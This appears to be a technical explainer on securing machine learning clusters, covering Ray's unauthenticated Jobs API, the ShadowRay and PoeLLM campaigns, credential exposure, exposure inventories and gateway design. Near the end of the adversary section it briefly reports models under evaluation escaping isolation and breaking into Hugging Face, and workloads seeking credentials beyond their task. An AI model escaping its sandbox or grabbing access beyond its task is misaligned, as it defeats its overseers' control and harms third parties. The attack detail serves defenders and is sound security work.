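# Securing distributed machine learning infrastructure: network exposure, least-privilege identities and egress control for training and serving clusters

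## What a machine learning cluster contains and what attackers want from it

A machine learning cluster is a group of computers used to train large models or to run trained ones for users. Most of these computers have accelerators, which are chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that do the arithmetic of neural networks quickly. A fast network connects the computers so that one program can run on many of them at once. Clusters range from a few machines to tens of thousands. Software starts the program on every machine, supplies it with data and stores the results. Anyone who can give that software instructions can run their own programs on a great deal of expensive hardware. Securing a cluster therefore mostly means limiting who can reach the software and what a program can reach once it is running.

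Supercomputing centres had clusters of this kind long before language models, and much of the vocabulary comes from them. A report for the US standards agency NIST, *High-Performance Computing Security Architecture, Threat Analysis, and Security Posture* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024), divides such a system into four zones: an access zone where people log in, a management zone for the administrative software, a computing zone and a storage zone. NIST later adapted 60 of its general security controls to clusters, including those that train AI models, in an "overlay" whose final text was published in May 2026 (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2026). A company that rents its machines from a cloud provider has the same four zones, though the provider runs part of them.

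### A training job, from the laptop to the accelerators

For example, a researcher wants to fine-tune a language model on 64 GPUs, with eight in each of eight machines. From her laptop, she opens a command line on the login host, the machine in the access zone that accepts connections from outside. She connects to a port, a number the machine uses to direct incoming connections to the right program. Remote login conventionally uses port 22, and encrypted web traffic uses port 443. A program listening on a port receives data from anyone who can reach that port. The program is responsible for checking who sent the data, and some programs on a cluster don't check.

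The login host does check both who she is (authentication) and what she may do (authorisation). Here, it authenticates her with a cryptographic key and a code from her phone. If a service authenticates users correctly but skips authorisation, any employee with a valid login can read or delete every other employee's jobs.

She then submits her workload, the general name for any program the cluster runs, by sending a short file to the orchestrator, the software that decides which machine runs which job. The file names the program, the data and the number of GPUs. Slurm is the usual orchestrator in supercomputing and Kubernetes in the cloud. Ray, a framework for spreading Python programs over many machines, often runs on top of Kubernetes. The services that accept and carry out instructions for a cluster form its control plane. In Kubernetes, the entry point to these services is a program called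 the API server.

The researcher sends the file with a token, a string of characters that the API server accepts as proof of identity. Most tokens work for anyone who holds them, so an attacker who steals one can use it. The server then looks up the researcher's role, a named set of permissions, which might only let her start jobs and read logs in her own team's part of the cluster. If the server accepts the request, the scheduler, another part of the control plane, picks eight machines with free GPUs. Ray has a simpler layout, in which a head node tracks the cluster and accepts jobs while worker nodes do the computing.

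The job starts in a container on each of the eight machines. A container packages a program with the libraries it needs, and the operating system gives it a separate view of files, processes and network. All containers on a machine share one kernel, the core of the operating system, so a kernel flaw can let a program escape its container and get into others on the same machine. A virtual machine has its own kernel, which runs on hardware simulated by software called a hypervisor, so an intruder has to break through the hypervisor as well. Kubernetes groups one or more containers that share a network address into a pod, the smallest unit it runs.

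The pods first need software, which they can fetch from a package mirror. This is an internal service that keeps copies of public code packages so that the worker nodes don't need their own internet connection. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes AI agents in sandboxes without internet access that could install packages from Artifactory, a package manager that OpenAI hosts internally and that could itself reach the internet.

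The job also needs data, which in this case is in cloud storage, and the storage service requires authentication too. Because the job can't enter a code from a phone, it uses a service identity, an account that belongs to a program instead of a person. On a rented machine, it commonly gets its credentials from the metadata service, a local address (169.254.169.254 on the large clouds) that returns configuration and temporary credentials for whatever role the operator has attached to the machine, without requiring a password. Unless the operator blocks access, any program on the machine that can send a web request to that address can get the same credentials. If the role covers every dataset in the company, a half-tested script on that machine can read them all.

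While the job runs, the pods exchange gradients, the corrections each has computed for the model's weights. They periodically save a checkpoint, a full copy of the weights, to storage. They also send progress figures to an experiment tracker, a database with a web page where researchers compare runs. A metrics exporter on each node publishes GPU load and temperature on its own port for monitoring software to collect. To look at intermediate results, the researcher may open a notebook server, a web application that runs whatever code she types into her browser. Anyone who gains access to the notebook can therefore run commands on the cluster.

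### A request to the finished model

After training, an operator loads the final checkpoint into a model server, a program that holds the weights in GPU memory and answers requests. A customer's application sends a prompt to the company's public address on port 443. A gateway, a service that authenticates and authorises every request, checks the customer's key and forwards the prompt to a model server with spare capacity. The answer comes back the same way.

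A customer's prompt is inbound traffic, and traffic between the gateway, the model server and the storage is internal. Outbound traffic, or egress, is whatever leaves a workload or the cluster. Egress rules mostly concern connections that a workload opens itself. The answer to the customer needs no such rule because it returns over the connection the customer opened, and a firewall that tracks connections lets it through. A plain model server therefore has little reason to open connections to the internet, and an operator can block them with little disruption. A training job with a package mirror needs almost as little internet access. Notebooks are harder to restrict because people use them to try things they have just found online.

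### Why ordinary web security does not carry over

A web server is supposed to run only its owner's code, so an attacker who gets it to run anything else has found a flaw, which the owner can fix. A cluster, however, is meant to run the code submitted to it. *Security*, a page in the documentation for the Ray framework, says that Ray "faithfully executes code that is passed to it", whether that code tunes a model or installs a rootkit, a program that hides an intruder. Strangers who can reach a Ray server may therefore be able to take it over without exploiting a flaw.

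The legitimate code is not especially trustworthy either. Drawing on experience at MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Prout (2024) writes in *HPC with Enhanced User Separation* that every user of a supercomputer is a software developer. But software is not most users' field, and some of what they run is a first prototype with bugs and no security built in. Prout argues that training users to write better code does not solve this, partly because new users arrive all the time, and concludes that the system has to supply the security. That seems right, so most of the controls in later sections sit outside the jobs.

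A second difference is that one job spans many machines, which must exchange data constantly and fast. The message-passing libraries that carry this traffic in supercomputing neither encrypt it nor check which machine is at the other end, and Prout reports that attempts to add such checks have not been widely adopted. Encrypting internal traffic "may not be practical at this time", according to the public draft of NIST's *High-Performance Computing (HPC) Security Overlay* (Guo, Licata and colleagues, 2025), which suggests private networks with no route to the outside as a substitute. A cluster is therefore weakly defended against an intruder who is already inside. The 2024 architecture by Guo and colleagues warns that, in some configurations, an intruder with administrator rights on one compute node has them on all. Storage has a similar weakness. The machine that mounts a shared file system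 usually enforces the file permissions itself, so a rogue machine that manages to mount it controls all the data.

Researchers also expect wide access and long sessions. Logging someone out after half an hour is a mild annoyance in an office system, but on a cluster it can hang a job that has run for days. According to the draft overlay, operators often let users stay logged in indefinitely. Users may value security only as far as it doesn't slow them down. This is understandable, because if encryption slows a cluster by a tenth, a tenth of a very large investment is lost.

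Stolen computing time has a market price, and an attacker can take it without copying any files. If a GPU rents for $2 an hour, someone who uses the researcher's 64 GPUs unnoticed for a 60-hour weekend has taken 64 × 60 × $2 = $7,680 worth of computing.

### What is worth stealing

Compute is the first asset, and the thief can use it directly, resell it or turn it into cryptocurrency.

The second is the model weights, which are the product of the whole training run and fit in a file. A model with 70 billion parameters at two bytes each takes up 140 gigabytes. Whoever has the file can run the model without its owner's restrictions. The ideas behind a model are harder to protect. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, from the US research organisation RAND, points out that these ideas are spread over source code, documents, experimental systems and people's heads, and that a glimpse of a screen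 can be enough to reveal some of them. An experiment tracker, which many teams treat as a harmless dashboard, holds many of them.

The third asset is data, including training text, customers' prompts and private evaluation sets. *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI-Based Systems* (2025) also lists records of human preferences, gradient updates and audit logs as assets.

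Attackers want the fourth, credentials, because they give access to the other three. A credential is a secret value that grants access to whoever holds it, and a cluster contains many of them. On its community blog, Microsoft lists what an intruder can find in one pod that serves a model: tokens for other services in the cluster, credentials for the systems that build and store software, and access to the cloud account through the pod's own identity. In Recorded Future's *2025 Cloud Threat Hunting and Defense Landscape* (2026), a survey by a threat intelligence company, every intrusion that got past the edge of a cloud environment involved valid accounts and the abuse of credentials. The survey covers clouds in general, but there is no apparent reason to expect machine learning clusters to fare better.

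### Four kinds of adversary

Opportunistic miners earn cryptocurrency on any machine that will run their program, regardless of who owns it. They used to get in mostly through weak passwords, but in the second half of 2025 attackers on Google Cloud, including miners, turned increasingly to unpatched third-party software, according to Google Cloud's *Cloud Threat Horizons Report* (2026). Such software accounted for 44.5% of entries, a figure quoted from the report in Security Boulevard's *Google Cloud Security Threat Horizons Report #13 (H1 2026) Is Out!* (2026). The most effective control against miners, and the cheapest, is keeping the cluster's services off the internet so that scans can't find them. The next most effective is patching, followed by an alarm for jobs that no legitimate user submitted.

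Credential thieves want keys that they can use or sell, and they are often the same people who mine cryptocurrency on stolen computing power. Microsoft (2026) described three recent break-ins at AI services. At a gateway running the LiteLLM software, the intruders read the provider keys and database password from the running program, prepared the machine for mining, deleted rival miners' scheduled tasks and used the password to copy more keys from the database. At a workflow system called Kestra, they searched other containers for secrets and also mined. At the document-retrieval system RAGFlow, they installed no miner but planted code to copy each new provider key as users entered it. These are only three cases, but they show why an operator who finds a miner and merely deletes it may have missed the larger loss, the stolen keys. The mining software was also optimized for CPUs, so monitoring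 only the GPUs could have missed it.

The most important defense against thieves is to leave little for them to find, by keeping few secrets, making them short-lived, and using least-privilege identities. Each such identity holds only the permissions its task needs, for only as long as it needs them. A gateway lets a cluster check every request in one place, but it also concentrates keys there. One security specialist told SiliconANGLE (2026) that a miner on an AI gateway is "a routine intrusion" that "lands on a privileged asset".

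States have more patience and money, and they may want the weights themselves. The usual reference is a 2024 RAND study by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. It identifies 38 ways of attacking model weights and sets five security levels to match attackers ranging from opportunistic criminals to the best-resourced national operations, according to Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary from one co-author's company. States also steal for money. Google Cloud traced to a North Korean group a campaign in which attackers broke out of containers on Kubernetes to take cryptocurrency. An operator should assume that a state will get in somewhere, and so needs controls that still work after a break-in. The most important are narrow access to the stored weights and limits on egress, since 140 gigabytes have to leave by some route. A state can also recruit an insider. For this sort of reason, *C8s*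 (2026) proposes a Kubernetes cluster that protects workloads even from the people who run it, though the design still relies on whoever houses the machines not to tamper with the chips.

The last adversary is a workload already running inside the cluster. Clusters run code that nobody has reviewed, such as a package that a researcher installed this morning, a dataset's own loading script, or commands that a model writes while practising a programming task. Such a workload may search for files and credentials outside its task even if nobody intended harm. Keeping outsiders out doesn't stop it, because the cluster itself started the program and gave it an identity. Isolation between jobs, least privilege and egress control have to contain it. These controls failed at two companies in July 2026, when models under evaluation at OpenAI escaped their isolation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform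 for sharing models and datasets. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) traces the entry to a malicious dataset that ran code on a processing machine.

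## Network exposure: services that run code for anyone who can reach them

A service's exposure is the set of parties who can open a network connection to it, whether or not anyone intended them to. A vulnerability is a flaw that lets a party do something the service's design forbids. A service can have either without the other. A model server with a serious bug, on a private network where only the gateway can reach it, has a vulnerability but little exposure. A notebook server that has no bugs but is open to the internet with its password turned off has no vulnerability in this sense, yet it is in far more danger, and patching it won't help.

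If a service runs submitted code without authenticating the sender, an attacker needs only network access to exploit it. The best-documented example is Ray. Attackers have taken over Ray clusters in at least two campaigns, and security researchers still disagree with Ray's maintainers about whether the software was at fault.

### What a stranger can do with a Ray dashboard

The head node of a Ray cluster runs a dashboard, by default on port 8265. The dashboard is a web page that shows the machines, the jobs and their logs. The same port serves the Jobs API, which programs use to submit work. A client submits a job by sending one web request containing a command, such as `python train.py`. Ray runs the command on the cluster and keeps the output for the client to fetch. Ray does not check who the client is unless the operator has turned on authentication.

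Code can reach a Ray cluster even when its dashboard is closed. Ray Client, which usually uses port 10001, lets a Python session on a laptop run functions on the cluster. The machines also send each other Python objects in a format based on pickle, and a pickled object can contain instructions that the receiving machine executes while loading it. Ray's security page lists this as an "implicit" way of running code, alongside explicitly submitting a job.

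### The dispute over CVE-2023-48022

CVE, the public catalogue of software flaws, lists the open Jobs API as CVE-2023-48022, a disputed entry. The maintainers say Ray is not intended for use outside a "strictly-controlled network environment" (quoted in *ShadowRay 2.0*, Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025).

The maintainers have a reasonable case for holding operators responsible when they expose a Ray dashboard to the internet. Ray is meant to run submitted code, so there is no faulty line to correct. A login page would also give limited protection. Ray is not designed to isolate jobs on the same cluster from each other, and it has no access rules for different developers, so anyone who got past the login could do everything. Ray's documentation therefore requires isolation outside the cluster. Whoever provides the machines must supply a controlled network, and workloads that need protection from each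 other should run on separate clusters.

But remote login also exists to run commands, and nobody would ship it without authentication. Lumelsky and Elbaz work for Oligo Security, which has an interest in the matter because it sells protection for running software, but they accept that Ray's design is safe on a trusted network. They complain that users often ignore the warning. They add that the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) and Google's database of open-source flaws still list the entry. Operators also can't fix the flaw by upgrading, because no version of Ray resolves it.

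Whether the open API counts as a vulnerability depends on whether it is judged by what its designers intended or by what users can reasonably expect. The label matters less than who should guard against a mistake that many users will predictably make. The maintainers have moved much closer to their critics' position by adding authentication to Ray and gradually turning it on by default.

### The two ShadowRay campaigns

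In March 2024, Oligo disclosed a first wave of attacks that it had observed from late 2023 and named ShadowRay. It called this the first known campaign against AI workloads. The attackers mined cryptocurrency, stole secrets and copied data from running workloads.

In early November 2025, Oligo found different attackers using the same open API, in a campaign that Lumelsky and Elbaz named ShadowRay 2.0. The attackers first sent jobs that only contacted an address they were watching, which showed them which servers would run a stranger's commands. When later jobs failed, the attackers read the error messages in Ray's job logs and corrected their code, much of which a language model had probably written.

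The attackers used ordinary job scheduling for lateral movement, which means spreading from one compromised machine to others. Ray lists a cluster's live nodes for anyone with access and lets them choose which node runs a job. The attackers requested the list and submitted one job per node. They didn't need a password or a flaw on the other machines. An exposed head node therefore exposes the whole cluster.

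The compromised machines fetched new instructions every 15 minutes from a repository on GitLab. GitLab removed it on November 5, but the attackers had a replacement on GitHub by November 10. When that one was taken down on November 17, they opened another the same day. The attackers limited their miners to about 60% of processor capacity and hid the GPU use from Ray's monitoring. This may help explain how the operation could have been running since September 2024, as Lumelsky and Elbaz suspect.

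### What the figure of 230,000 servers counts

Lumelsky and Elbaz write that more than 230,000 Ray servers are exposed to the internet, compared with the few thousand that Oligo saw during the first campaign. The data come from Shodan, a search engine that connects to addresses across the internet and records the responses. The figure is therefore closest to a count of addresses that responded like a Ray dashboard, and it doesn't measure the size of the botnet, the attackers' network of hijacked machines. Lumelsky and Elbaz describe only "a portion" as confirmed vulnerable or already compromised, and say that some are honeypots, decoys that researchers set up to attract attackers.

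In 2025, almost any genuine Ray dashboard that a stranger could reach would have run the stranger's code, unless it was behind a separate login. Owners couldn't rely on patching, which makes many reachable servers safe with most other software. The main uncertainty is therefore how many of the 230,000 were genuine. Some machines may also have been counted more than once, because one machine can appear under several addresses. The count leaves out dashboards that are open only to a company's internal network, because Shodan can't see them even if many people can reach them.

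The post's numbers are inconsistent. It also gives the total as "over 200,000", and beside a graph it calls this a tenfold increase, which implies a starting point of about 20,000, not a few thousand. Daily Security Review's *ShadowRay 2.0 Botnet Campaign Exploits Ray Clusters for Cryptomining* reports only over 5,000 publicly accessible nodes, which it attributes only to "security scans". The two counts differ by a factor of 46. Different definitions might explain the gap, or the lower figure might be old. It seems safe to conclude that thousands of Ray servers are open, but not that there are hundreds of thousands of real clusters among them.

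### Token authentication

Ray 2.52.0, released on November 26, 2025, added token authentication. When the operator sets `RAY_AUTH_MODE` to `token`, every client and node must send a token with each request. Ray's design description, *Token Authentication*, specifies "a single, statically generated token" for the dashboard, the service that keeps the cluster's state, and the rest of the control plane. The cluster checks only that the sender's token matches its own, so it cannot identify which person or program sent the request, and everyone with the token has the same powers. On Kubernetes, Ray can instead accept a separate account for each user, with a role that names the cluster the user may submit to.

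The token would have stopped the ShadowRay attackers at their first request if the operator had turned it on. Anyscale, which develops Ray, announced the feature as making "secure-by-default the new norm", but version 2.52.0 shipped with it off. NVD later catalogued that default separately, in *CVE-2025-34351 Detail*. VulnCheck's advisory, *Anyscale Ray v2.52.0 Token Authentication Disabled by Default Insecure Configuration*, rates its severity at 9.3 out of 10. This entry seems more useful than the disputed one, because the maintainers can change a default.

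Ray's developers have been slow to make authentication the default. The token was still optional on August 19, 2026, when Saglam (2026), writing for Anyscale in *CVE-2025-62593 and the CISA KEV listing*, said the company was working on making it the default. Version 2.59, released in October, turned it on for clusters that a Python script starts on its own machine. According to Ray's user guide, a head node started by hand uses authentication only if a token already exists on that machine. Otherwise it starts without authentication and logs a warning. Version 2.61 is due to require a token on every cluster unless the operator opts out, and a head node without one will not start. At the end of November 2026, however, the newest release on PyPI, the public index of Python packages, was 2.60.1, so authentication on clusters of several machines still depended on the operator setting up a token.

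A new default also takes time to reach running clusters. pepy.tech's *ray* download statistics show that eight versions between 2.53 and 2.58 made up just over half of downloads over a three-month period when 2.59.0 was the latest. All eight include the token but leave it off by default. Automated test systems account for some of these downloads, so the figure is only a rough guide to what operators run.

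Ray's maintainers say that token authentication is "not an alternative" to a controlled network. One reason is that it doesn't encrypt traffic. Ray sends the token in the header of each request, so anyone who can observe a plain HTTP connection can read it. The token never expires, so a thief can use it until the operator restarts the cluster with a different one. Each node also stores the token in an unencrypted file. A malicious job running under the same user account as Ray can presumably read that file, and the attacker can then submit more jobs from anywhere that can reach the port. The guide recommends sending traffic through an encrypted tunnel or private network, or placing an encrypting proxy in front of the cluster.

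### Notebooks, trackers and model servers

Jupyter, the most common notebook server, normally requires a token or password, but users can turn this off, and tutorials sometimes include that step. An experiment tracker usually doesn't run visitors' code, but a stranger who can open it may see every configuration a team has tried. Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own machine, ordinarily doesn't require a key, so anyone who can reach it can use the GPU for free.

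LiteLLM, the gateway software attacked in one of the break-ins Microsoft described, does require a key. Its documentation has long used `sk-1234` as the example of an administrator's key, and some operators copied it. The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways* (2026) reports that the security company Wiz tested 3,074 exposed LiteLLM gateways and found that 294 (9.6%) accepted this key. This is better evidence than a count of servers because Wiz established what a stranger could do after connecting.

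Black Lotus Labs, the research group of the network operator Lumen, reported in October 2026 that the PoeLLM botnet had compromised more than 3,400 servers since April. *Cryptomining botnet hides C2 addresses in GitHub poem, infects over 3,400 servers* (Markovic, 2026) describes the victims as mostly AI tools such as LiteLLM and Ollama. The malware mines cryptocurrency and uses its victims to find and attack more servers. *PoeLLM malware has assembled a sweeping botnet* (Kapko, 2026) reports that if defenders block one attacking machine, the botnet's operator can switch to any of hundreds of others. The malware finds its current control server by reading a poem on GitHub, in which four words stand for the four numbers of an internet address.

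Unlike the attackers on Ray, PoeLLM's operator probably needed a bug. The most likely way into the LiteLLM servers was a flaw with a fix available since April, according to Tom's Hardware's *Cryptomining malware used poetry to infect more than 3,400 servers, researchers say*. If so, these servers were both vulnerable and exposed, and fixing either problem would have prevented the attack. Operators of exposed Ray clusters had no patch to install before version 2.52, so they could only remove the exposure.

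| Servers | Number | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ray | over 230,000 | Reachable, including decoys | Lumelsky and Elbaz |
| Ray | over 5,000 | Reachable | Daily Security Review |
| LiteLLM | 3,074 | Reachable | The Hacker News |
| LiteLLM | 294 | Open to anyone who tries the example key | The Hacker News |
| LiteLLM, Ollama and others | over 3,400 | Compromised by one botnet | Kapko |

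The ratio of two rows is valid only if both come from the same scan. For example, PoeLLM's victims include servers that run Gitea, which hosts code, and Gotenberg, which converts documents, so the 3,400 figure is not a share of the LiteLLM gateways that Wiz found.

### How exposure arises by accident

Ray dashboards are usually exposed to the internet by accident. Somebody can't reach the dashboard, changes settings until it works, and doesn't notice that others can now reach it too.

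The most common such setting is the address on which a program listens. Suppose a head node has the private address 10.0.0.5, for traffic within the cluster, and the public address 203.0.113.7. A program can listen on either. It can also listen on 127.0.0.1, the loopback address, which accepts connections only from the same machine, or on 0.0.0.0, which means all of the machine's addresses and is called binding to all interfaces. If a program binds to all interfaces, the firewall determines whether machines outside the cluster can reach it through the public address.

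| Dashboard listens on | Firewall admits to port 8265 | Who can connect |
|---|---|---|
| 127.0.0.1 | Anyone | Programs on the head node |
| 10.0.0.5 | Anyone | Every machine and job on the private network |
| 0.0.0.0 | The private network and the office | The private network and everyone in the office |
| 0.0.0.0 | Anyone | The whole internet |

In the third row, one careless firewall rule is enough to expose the cluster to everyone. Such a rule is easy to write by mistake, because 0.0.0.0/0 means every address on the internet. An engineer who adds it for a ten-minute test may well forget to remove it. A rule that blocks a port may also cover only IPv4, the older form of internet address, and leave the same port open over the newer IPv6.

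Binding to all interfaces looks normal in a container, because the loopback address is reachable only from inside that container, and a program that other containers must reach has to listen more widely. This does no harm until someone publishes the port on the host, which Docker does on all the host's addresses by default. Saglam advises operators to search cluster configurations, container images and installation templates for `--dashboard-host=0.0.0.0`, which makes the Ray dashboard listen on every address.

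Outside attackers can sometimes reach a service even if it listens only on the loopback address. Before version 2.52.0, Ray tried to stop web pages from sending commands to a copy of Ray on a developer's laptop by rejecting any request whose header identified the sender as a browser. In Firefox and Safari, however, a script could change that header. The attackers' page also used DNS rebinding, in which a website's name first leads to the attacker's server and then to the visitor's own machine, so that the browser treats both as the same site. A developer who opened the page, or was shown a malicious advertisement, could end up running the attacker's commands. This flaw, CVE-2025-62593, was clearly a vulnerability because it bypassed a protection Ray had tried to provide. The US cybersecurity agency CISA added it to its list of actively exploited flaws on August 17, 2026, and gave federal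 civilian agencies three days to deal with it.

Load balancers are another common cause. These spread incoming requests over several servers, and on most clouds a Kubernetes user can create one by changing a single word. The following configuration gives the dashboard an address that works only inside the cluster:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Service
metadata:
  name: ray-dashboard
spec:
  type: ClusterIP
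  selector:
    ray.io/node-type: head
  ports:
    - port: 8265
```

Changing the dashboard's Service type from `ClusterIP` to `LoadBalancer` gives it a public address within minutes on many clouds. The change looks harmless in review, and the person who made it sees only that the dashboard now opens on their laptop. It is safer to keep `ClusterIP` and run `kubectl port-forward svc/ray-dashboard 8265:8265` on the laptop. This sends the connection through the Kubernetes API server, which first checks the user's identity and permissions. Other pods in the cluster can still reach the dashboard unless network rules block them.

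A forwarded port can itself expose the cluster. By default, the command above listens only on the laptop's loopback address. With the option `--address 0.0.0.0`, it accepts connections from anyone on the same office or café network and passes them to the cluster under the laptop owner's permissions. Public tunnelling services give a local port a web address that anyone can open. The tunnel gets through the company's firewall because it is an outgoing connection of a kind the firewall already allows.

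### Taking inventory from outside and from inside

An operator needs both a scan from outside the network and a list, compiled inside it, of every listening program. The scan shows what strangers can reach today but misses services open only to staff or to other jobs. The list includes those services but doesn't always show which programs the firewall protects.

From a machine with no connection to the company's network, and only against addresses that the company owns or has permission to test:

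1. List every public address in every cloud account, including those of load balancers and forgotten test projects, in both IPv4 and IPv6.
2. Scan all 65,535 TCP ports on each address. Checking only familiar ones, such as 8265 for Ray, 8888 for Jupyter and 11434 for Ollama, misses services that someone has moved.
3. Send each service that answers a harmless request without credentials, such as one for its version or its list of jobs. A Ray cluster with the token on should refuse with an error such as ["Missing authentication token"]. Try the example passwords and keys from the product's documentation too.
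4. Look up the same addresses on Shodan, which may show a port that was open last month and has since closed. An open port that has closed still calls for a check of whether anyone used it.

From inside:

1. On every node, list the listening programs and their addresses; on Linux, `ss -tlnp` does this. Anything on 0.0.0.0, or on `[::]`, its IPv6 counterpart, needs a reason.
2. In Kubernetes, list all services of type `LoadBalancer` or `NodePort`, which opens a port on every node, and all pods that use the host's own network.
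3. Search the firewall rules for 0.0.0.0/0 and its IPv6 counterpart, ::/0.
4. Start an ordinary job with no special permissions and try to connect from it to the Ray dashboard, the Kubernetes API server, the notebooks and the tracker. This shows what a compromised job could reach.
5. Check the places that people overlook. Saglam lists pinned software versions, base images, the images that automated build systems use, and notebook environments that have been running for a long time.

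For each service found, the operator records its owner and which parties need to connect, then compares that list with the parties that can. Even internal connections should be strictly limited, because every host inside Ray's network boundary is, as Saglam puts it, "in effect, authorized to submit work to the cluster". A dashboard that three engineers use but 2,000 machines can reach has 2,000 potential ways in, even if no scan from the internet finds it. The inventory goes out of date with the next configuration change, so the outside scan should run on a schedule, at least daily for a cluster whose users can create load balancers.

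## Gateways: one authenticated way into the cluster

Closing a cluster's ports keeps strangers out, but researchers and customers still need access. They get it through a gateway, a service that authenticates and authorises every request before passing it on to the cluster. The gateway has to be the only route, because if the Ray dashboard also accepts connections from the office network, anyone in the office can bypass the gateway's checks.

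### Five kinds of gateway

People use the word "gateway" for at least five kinds of service, some of which check less than the definition requires. A virtual private network (VPN) connects a laptop to the private network through an encrypted tunnel. A bastion host is a hardened machine that users log in to from outside the network to reach machines inside it. An identity-aware proxy forwards a request to an internal web page only if the sender has logged in with an account that may use that page. A job-submission service, such as the Kubernetes API server, accepts job descriptions and has the cluster run the jobs. A model API gateway forwards prompts to the company's own model servers or to outside providers.

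| Gateway | What it checks | Layer | What an admitted user can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPN | The user's login, when the tunnel opens | Network: addresses and ports | Connect to any service that the private network lets the laptop reach |
| Bastion host | The user's key and code, at each login | Login session | Run commands on the bastion and open connections from it |
| Identity-aware proxy | Account and group, at each web request | Application: web requests | Do whatever the page behind it allows |
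| Job-submission service | Account, and whether its role permits this job | Application: job descriptions | Run any code, with the job's identity and network access |
| Model API gateway | Key, requested model and remaining budget | Application: prompts | Send prompts until the budget runs out |

A VPN and a bastion host authenticate a person once and then let all their later traffic through, so strictly speaking they don't meet the definition. A VPN can't distinguish viewing a Ray dashboard from submitting a job to it. If the dashboard has no authentication of its own, anyone with a stolen VPN login can run code on the cluster. A VPN therefore works best as an outer layer, with a stricter gateway behind it.

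Checking requests more closely doesn't always leave the user with less power. The job-submission service inspects far more of each request than a VPN does, but its purpose is to run code. An attacker with a researcher's stolen account can therefore do a great deal there, however carefully the service checks the account.

### A job submission from login to worker

Suppose a company runs a Ray cluster called `finetune` on Kubernetes, in the namespace `team-a`. A namespace is a named division of Kubernetes to which the operator can attach roles and network rules. None of the machines has a public address. The only service open to the internet is an identity-aware proxy, which runs in its own namespace, `gateway`.

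A small program on the researcher's laptop opens the company's login page, where she enters her password and touches a security key. The company's identity service gives the program a signed token that names her and her groups and expires in an hour. She then runs `ray job submit` with the proxy's address, and the command sends the token with the job.

The proxy checks the token's signature and expiry date, reads the user's groups and compares the request with its rules. Ray accepts new jobs as POST requests to `/api/jobs/`, while a GET request to the same path only lists existing jobs.

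| Sender | Request | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| No valid token | Any | Refuse |
| Researcher in team B | POST | Refuse |
| Viewer in team A | GET | Forward |
| Viewer in team A | POST | Refuse |
| Researcher in team A | POST | Forward and log her name |

A proxy that only authenticated users would let the researcher from team B submit jobs to team A's cluster, because his login is valid. The viewer could also submit jobs there if the proxy authorised people by page without checking the type of request.

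The proxy then replaces her token with Ray's own, which she never sees, and forwards the job to `ray-dashboard.team-a.svc.cluster.local` on port 8265. This is the internal name of the dashboard's `ClusterIP` Service. An inbound network policy keeps other pods from using it:

```yaml
apiVersion: networking.k8s.io/v1
kind: NetworkPolicy
metadata:
  name: finetune-inbound
  namespace: team-a
spec:
  podSelector:
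    matchLabels:
      ray.io/cluster: finetune
  policyTypes: [Ingress]
  ingress:
    - from:
        - podSelector:
            matchLabels:
              ray.io/cluster: finetune
    - from:
        - namespaceSelector:
            matchLabels:
              kubernetes.io/metadata.name: gateway
          podSelector:
            matchLabels:
              app: auth-proxy
      ports:
        - protocol: TCP
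          port: 8265
```

The policy applies to every pod in the Ray cluster. It lets these pods connect to each other on any port, lets the proxy connect to port 8265, and blocks all other incoming connections. In the second rule, `namespaceSelector` and `podSelector` share one hyphen, so a sender must match both. If each had its own hyphen, matching either would be enough, and every pod in the `gateway` namespace could reach the dashboard. The policy has no effect unless the cluster's network software enforces such policies, and Kubernetes accepts the file either way. Anyone who can create a pod in `team-a` can also gain access by giving it the label `ray.io/cluster: finetune`.

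Port forwarding is a second way into the cluster and generally bypasses the network policy, so the operator has to decide whose role allows it. Ray's token still helps, because Ray checks it on forwarded connections too. But anyone whose role can read the namespace's secrets can get the token with a single command, which Ray's guide to token authentication on Kubernetes provides. KubeRay, the software that manages Ray on Kubernetes, also puts the token in the environment of every Ray container, where a job may be able to read it.

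After the head node accepts a job, it passes work to the workers. Ordinary TLS, the encryption behind https, makes a server prove its identity with a certificate, a signed file that ties a name to a cryptographic key. Mutual TLS (mTLS) makes the client do so too. When a worker connects to the head node, each checks that the Ray cluster's own certificate authority signed the other's certificate, and the two encrypt whatever they send. A pod that gets past the network policy but has no certificate cannot complete the connection. However, the certificates identify machines, and a malicious job on a worker may be able to use that worker's certificate.

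Red Hat's OpenShift AI platform sets up most of this automatically. Since version 3.0, its "controlled network environment" gives every new Ray cluster mTLS with automatically managed certificates, a dashboard behind the platform's login, and a network policy that blocks other pods. Red Hat says the mTLS covers all communication within the cluster. An operator should still check whether that includes gradients, because GPUs usually exchange them through a separate library.

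Google's advice is similar but leaves more to the operator. Bernsen and Thomas (2024), in *How to secure Ray on Google Kubernetes Engine*, recommend one namespace per Ray cluster, network policies, Google's identity-aware proxy and machines without public addresses. Their templates protect only the clusters whose operators use them, and their list omits mTLS. They also suggest withholding the Kubernetes token that pods receive by default, since Ray jobs rarely need to call the API server. They consider this design sufficient only for trusted code and for "teams that trust each other with their data". Other teams should have separate Kubernetes clusters. A gateway can't remove this limit, because it doesn't control what a job does after it starts.

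### The access zone and Slurm

Supercomputing centres build the gateway into the system's layout. *High-Performance Computing Security* (Guo, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2024) describes four zones, of which only the access zone connects directly to outside networks. This zone contains login nodes, data-transfer machines and often web portals, so there are several ways in, and each needs strict authentication. The transfer machines need particular care because centres often don't put an ordinary firewall in front of them, as it would slow large transfers.

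The public draft of NIST's *High-Performance Computing Security Overlay* (2025) allows every authorised account into the access zone but only administrators into the management zone. Users may enter only the compute nodes the scheduler assigned to them. They can read and write files on the storage system but can't log in to its servers.

This fits Slurm well. A researcher connects to a login node and runs `sbatch train.sh`, which sends her job to Slurm's controller in the management zone. The controller accepts requests only from machines inside the cluster, and she has no login there. When the job starts on eight nodes, she can log in to those eight to debug it. The `pam_slurm_adopt` add-on refuses logins from anyone who has no job on the node. In the cloud, researchers' laptops often connect straight to the Kubernetes API server, which is part of the control plane. An operator can copy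 the Slurm arrangement by giving the API server a private address behind a VPN or bastion host.

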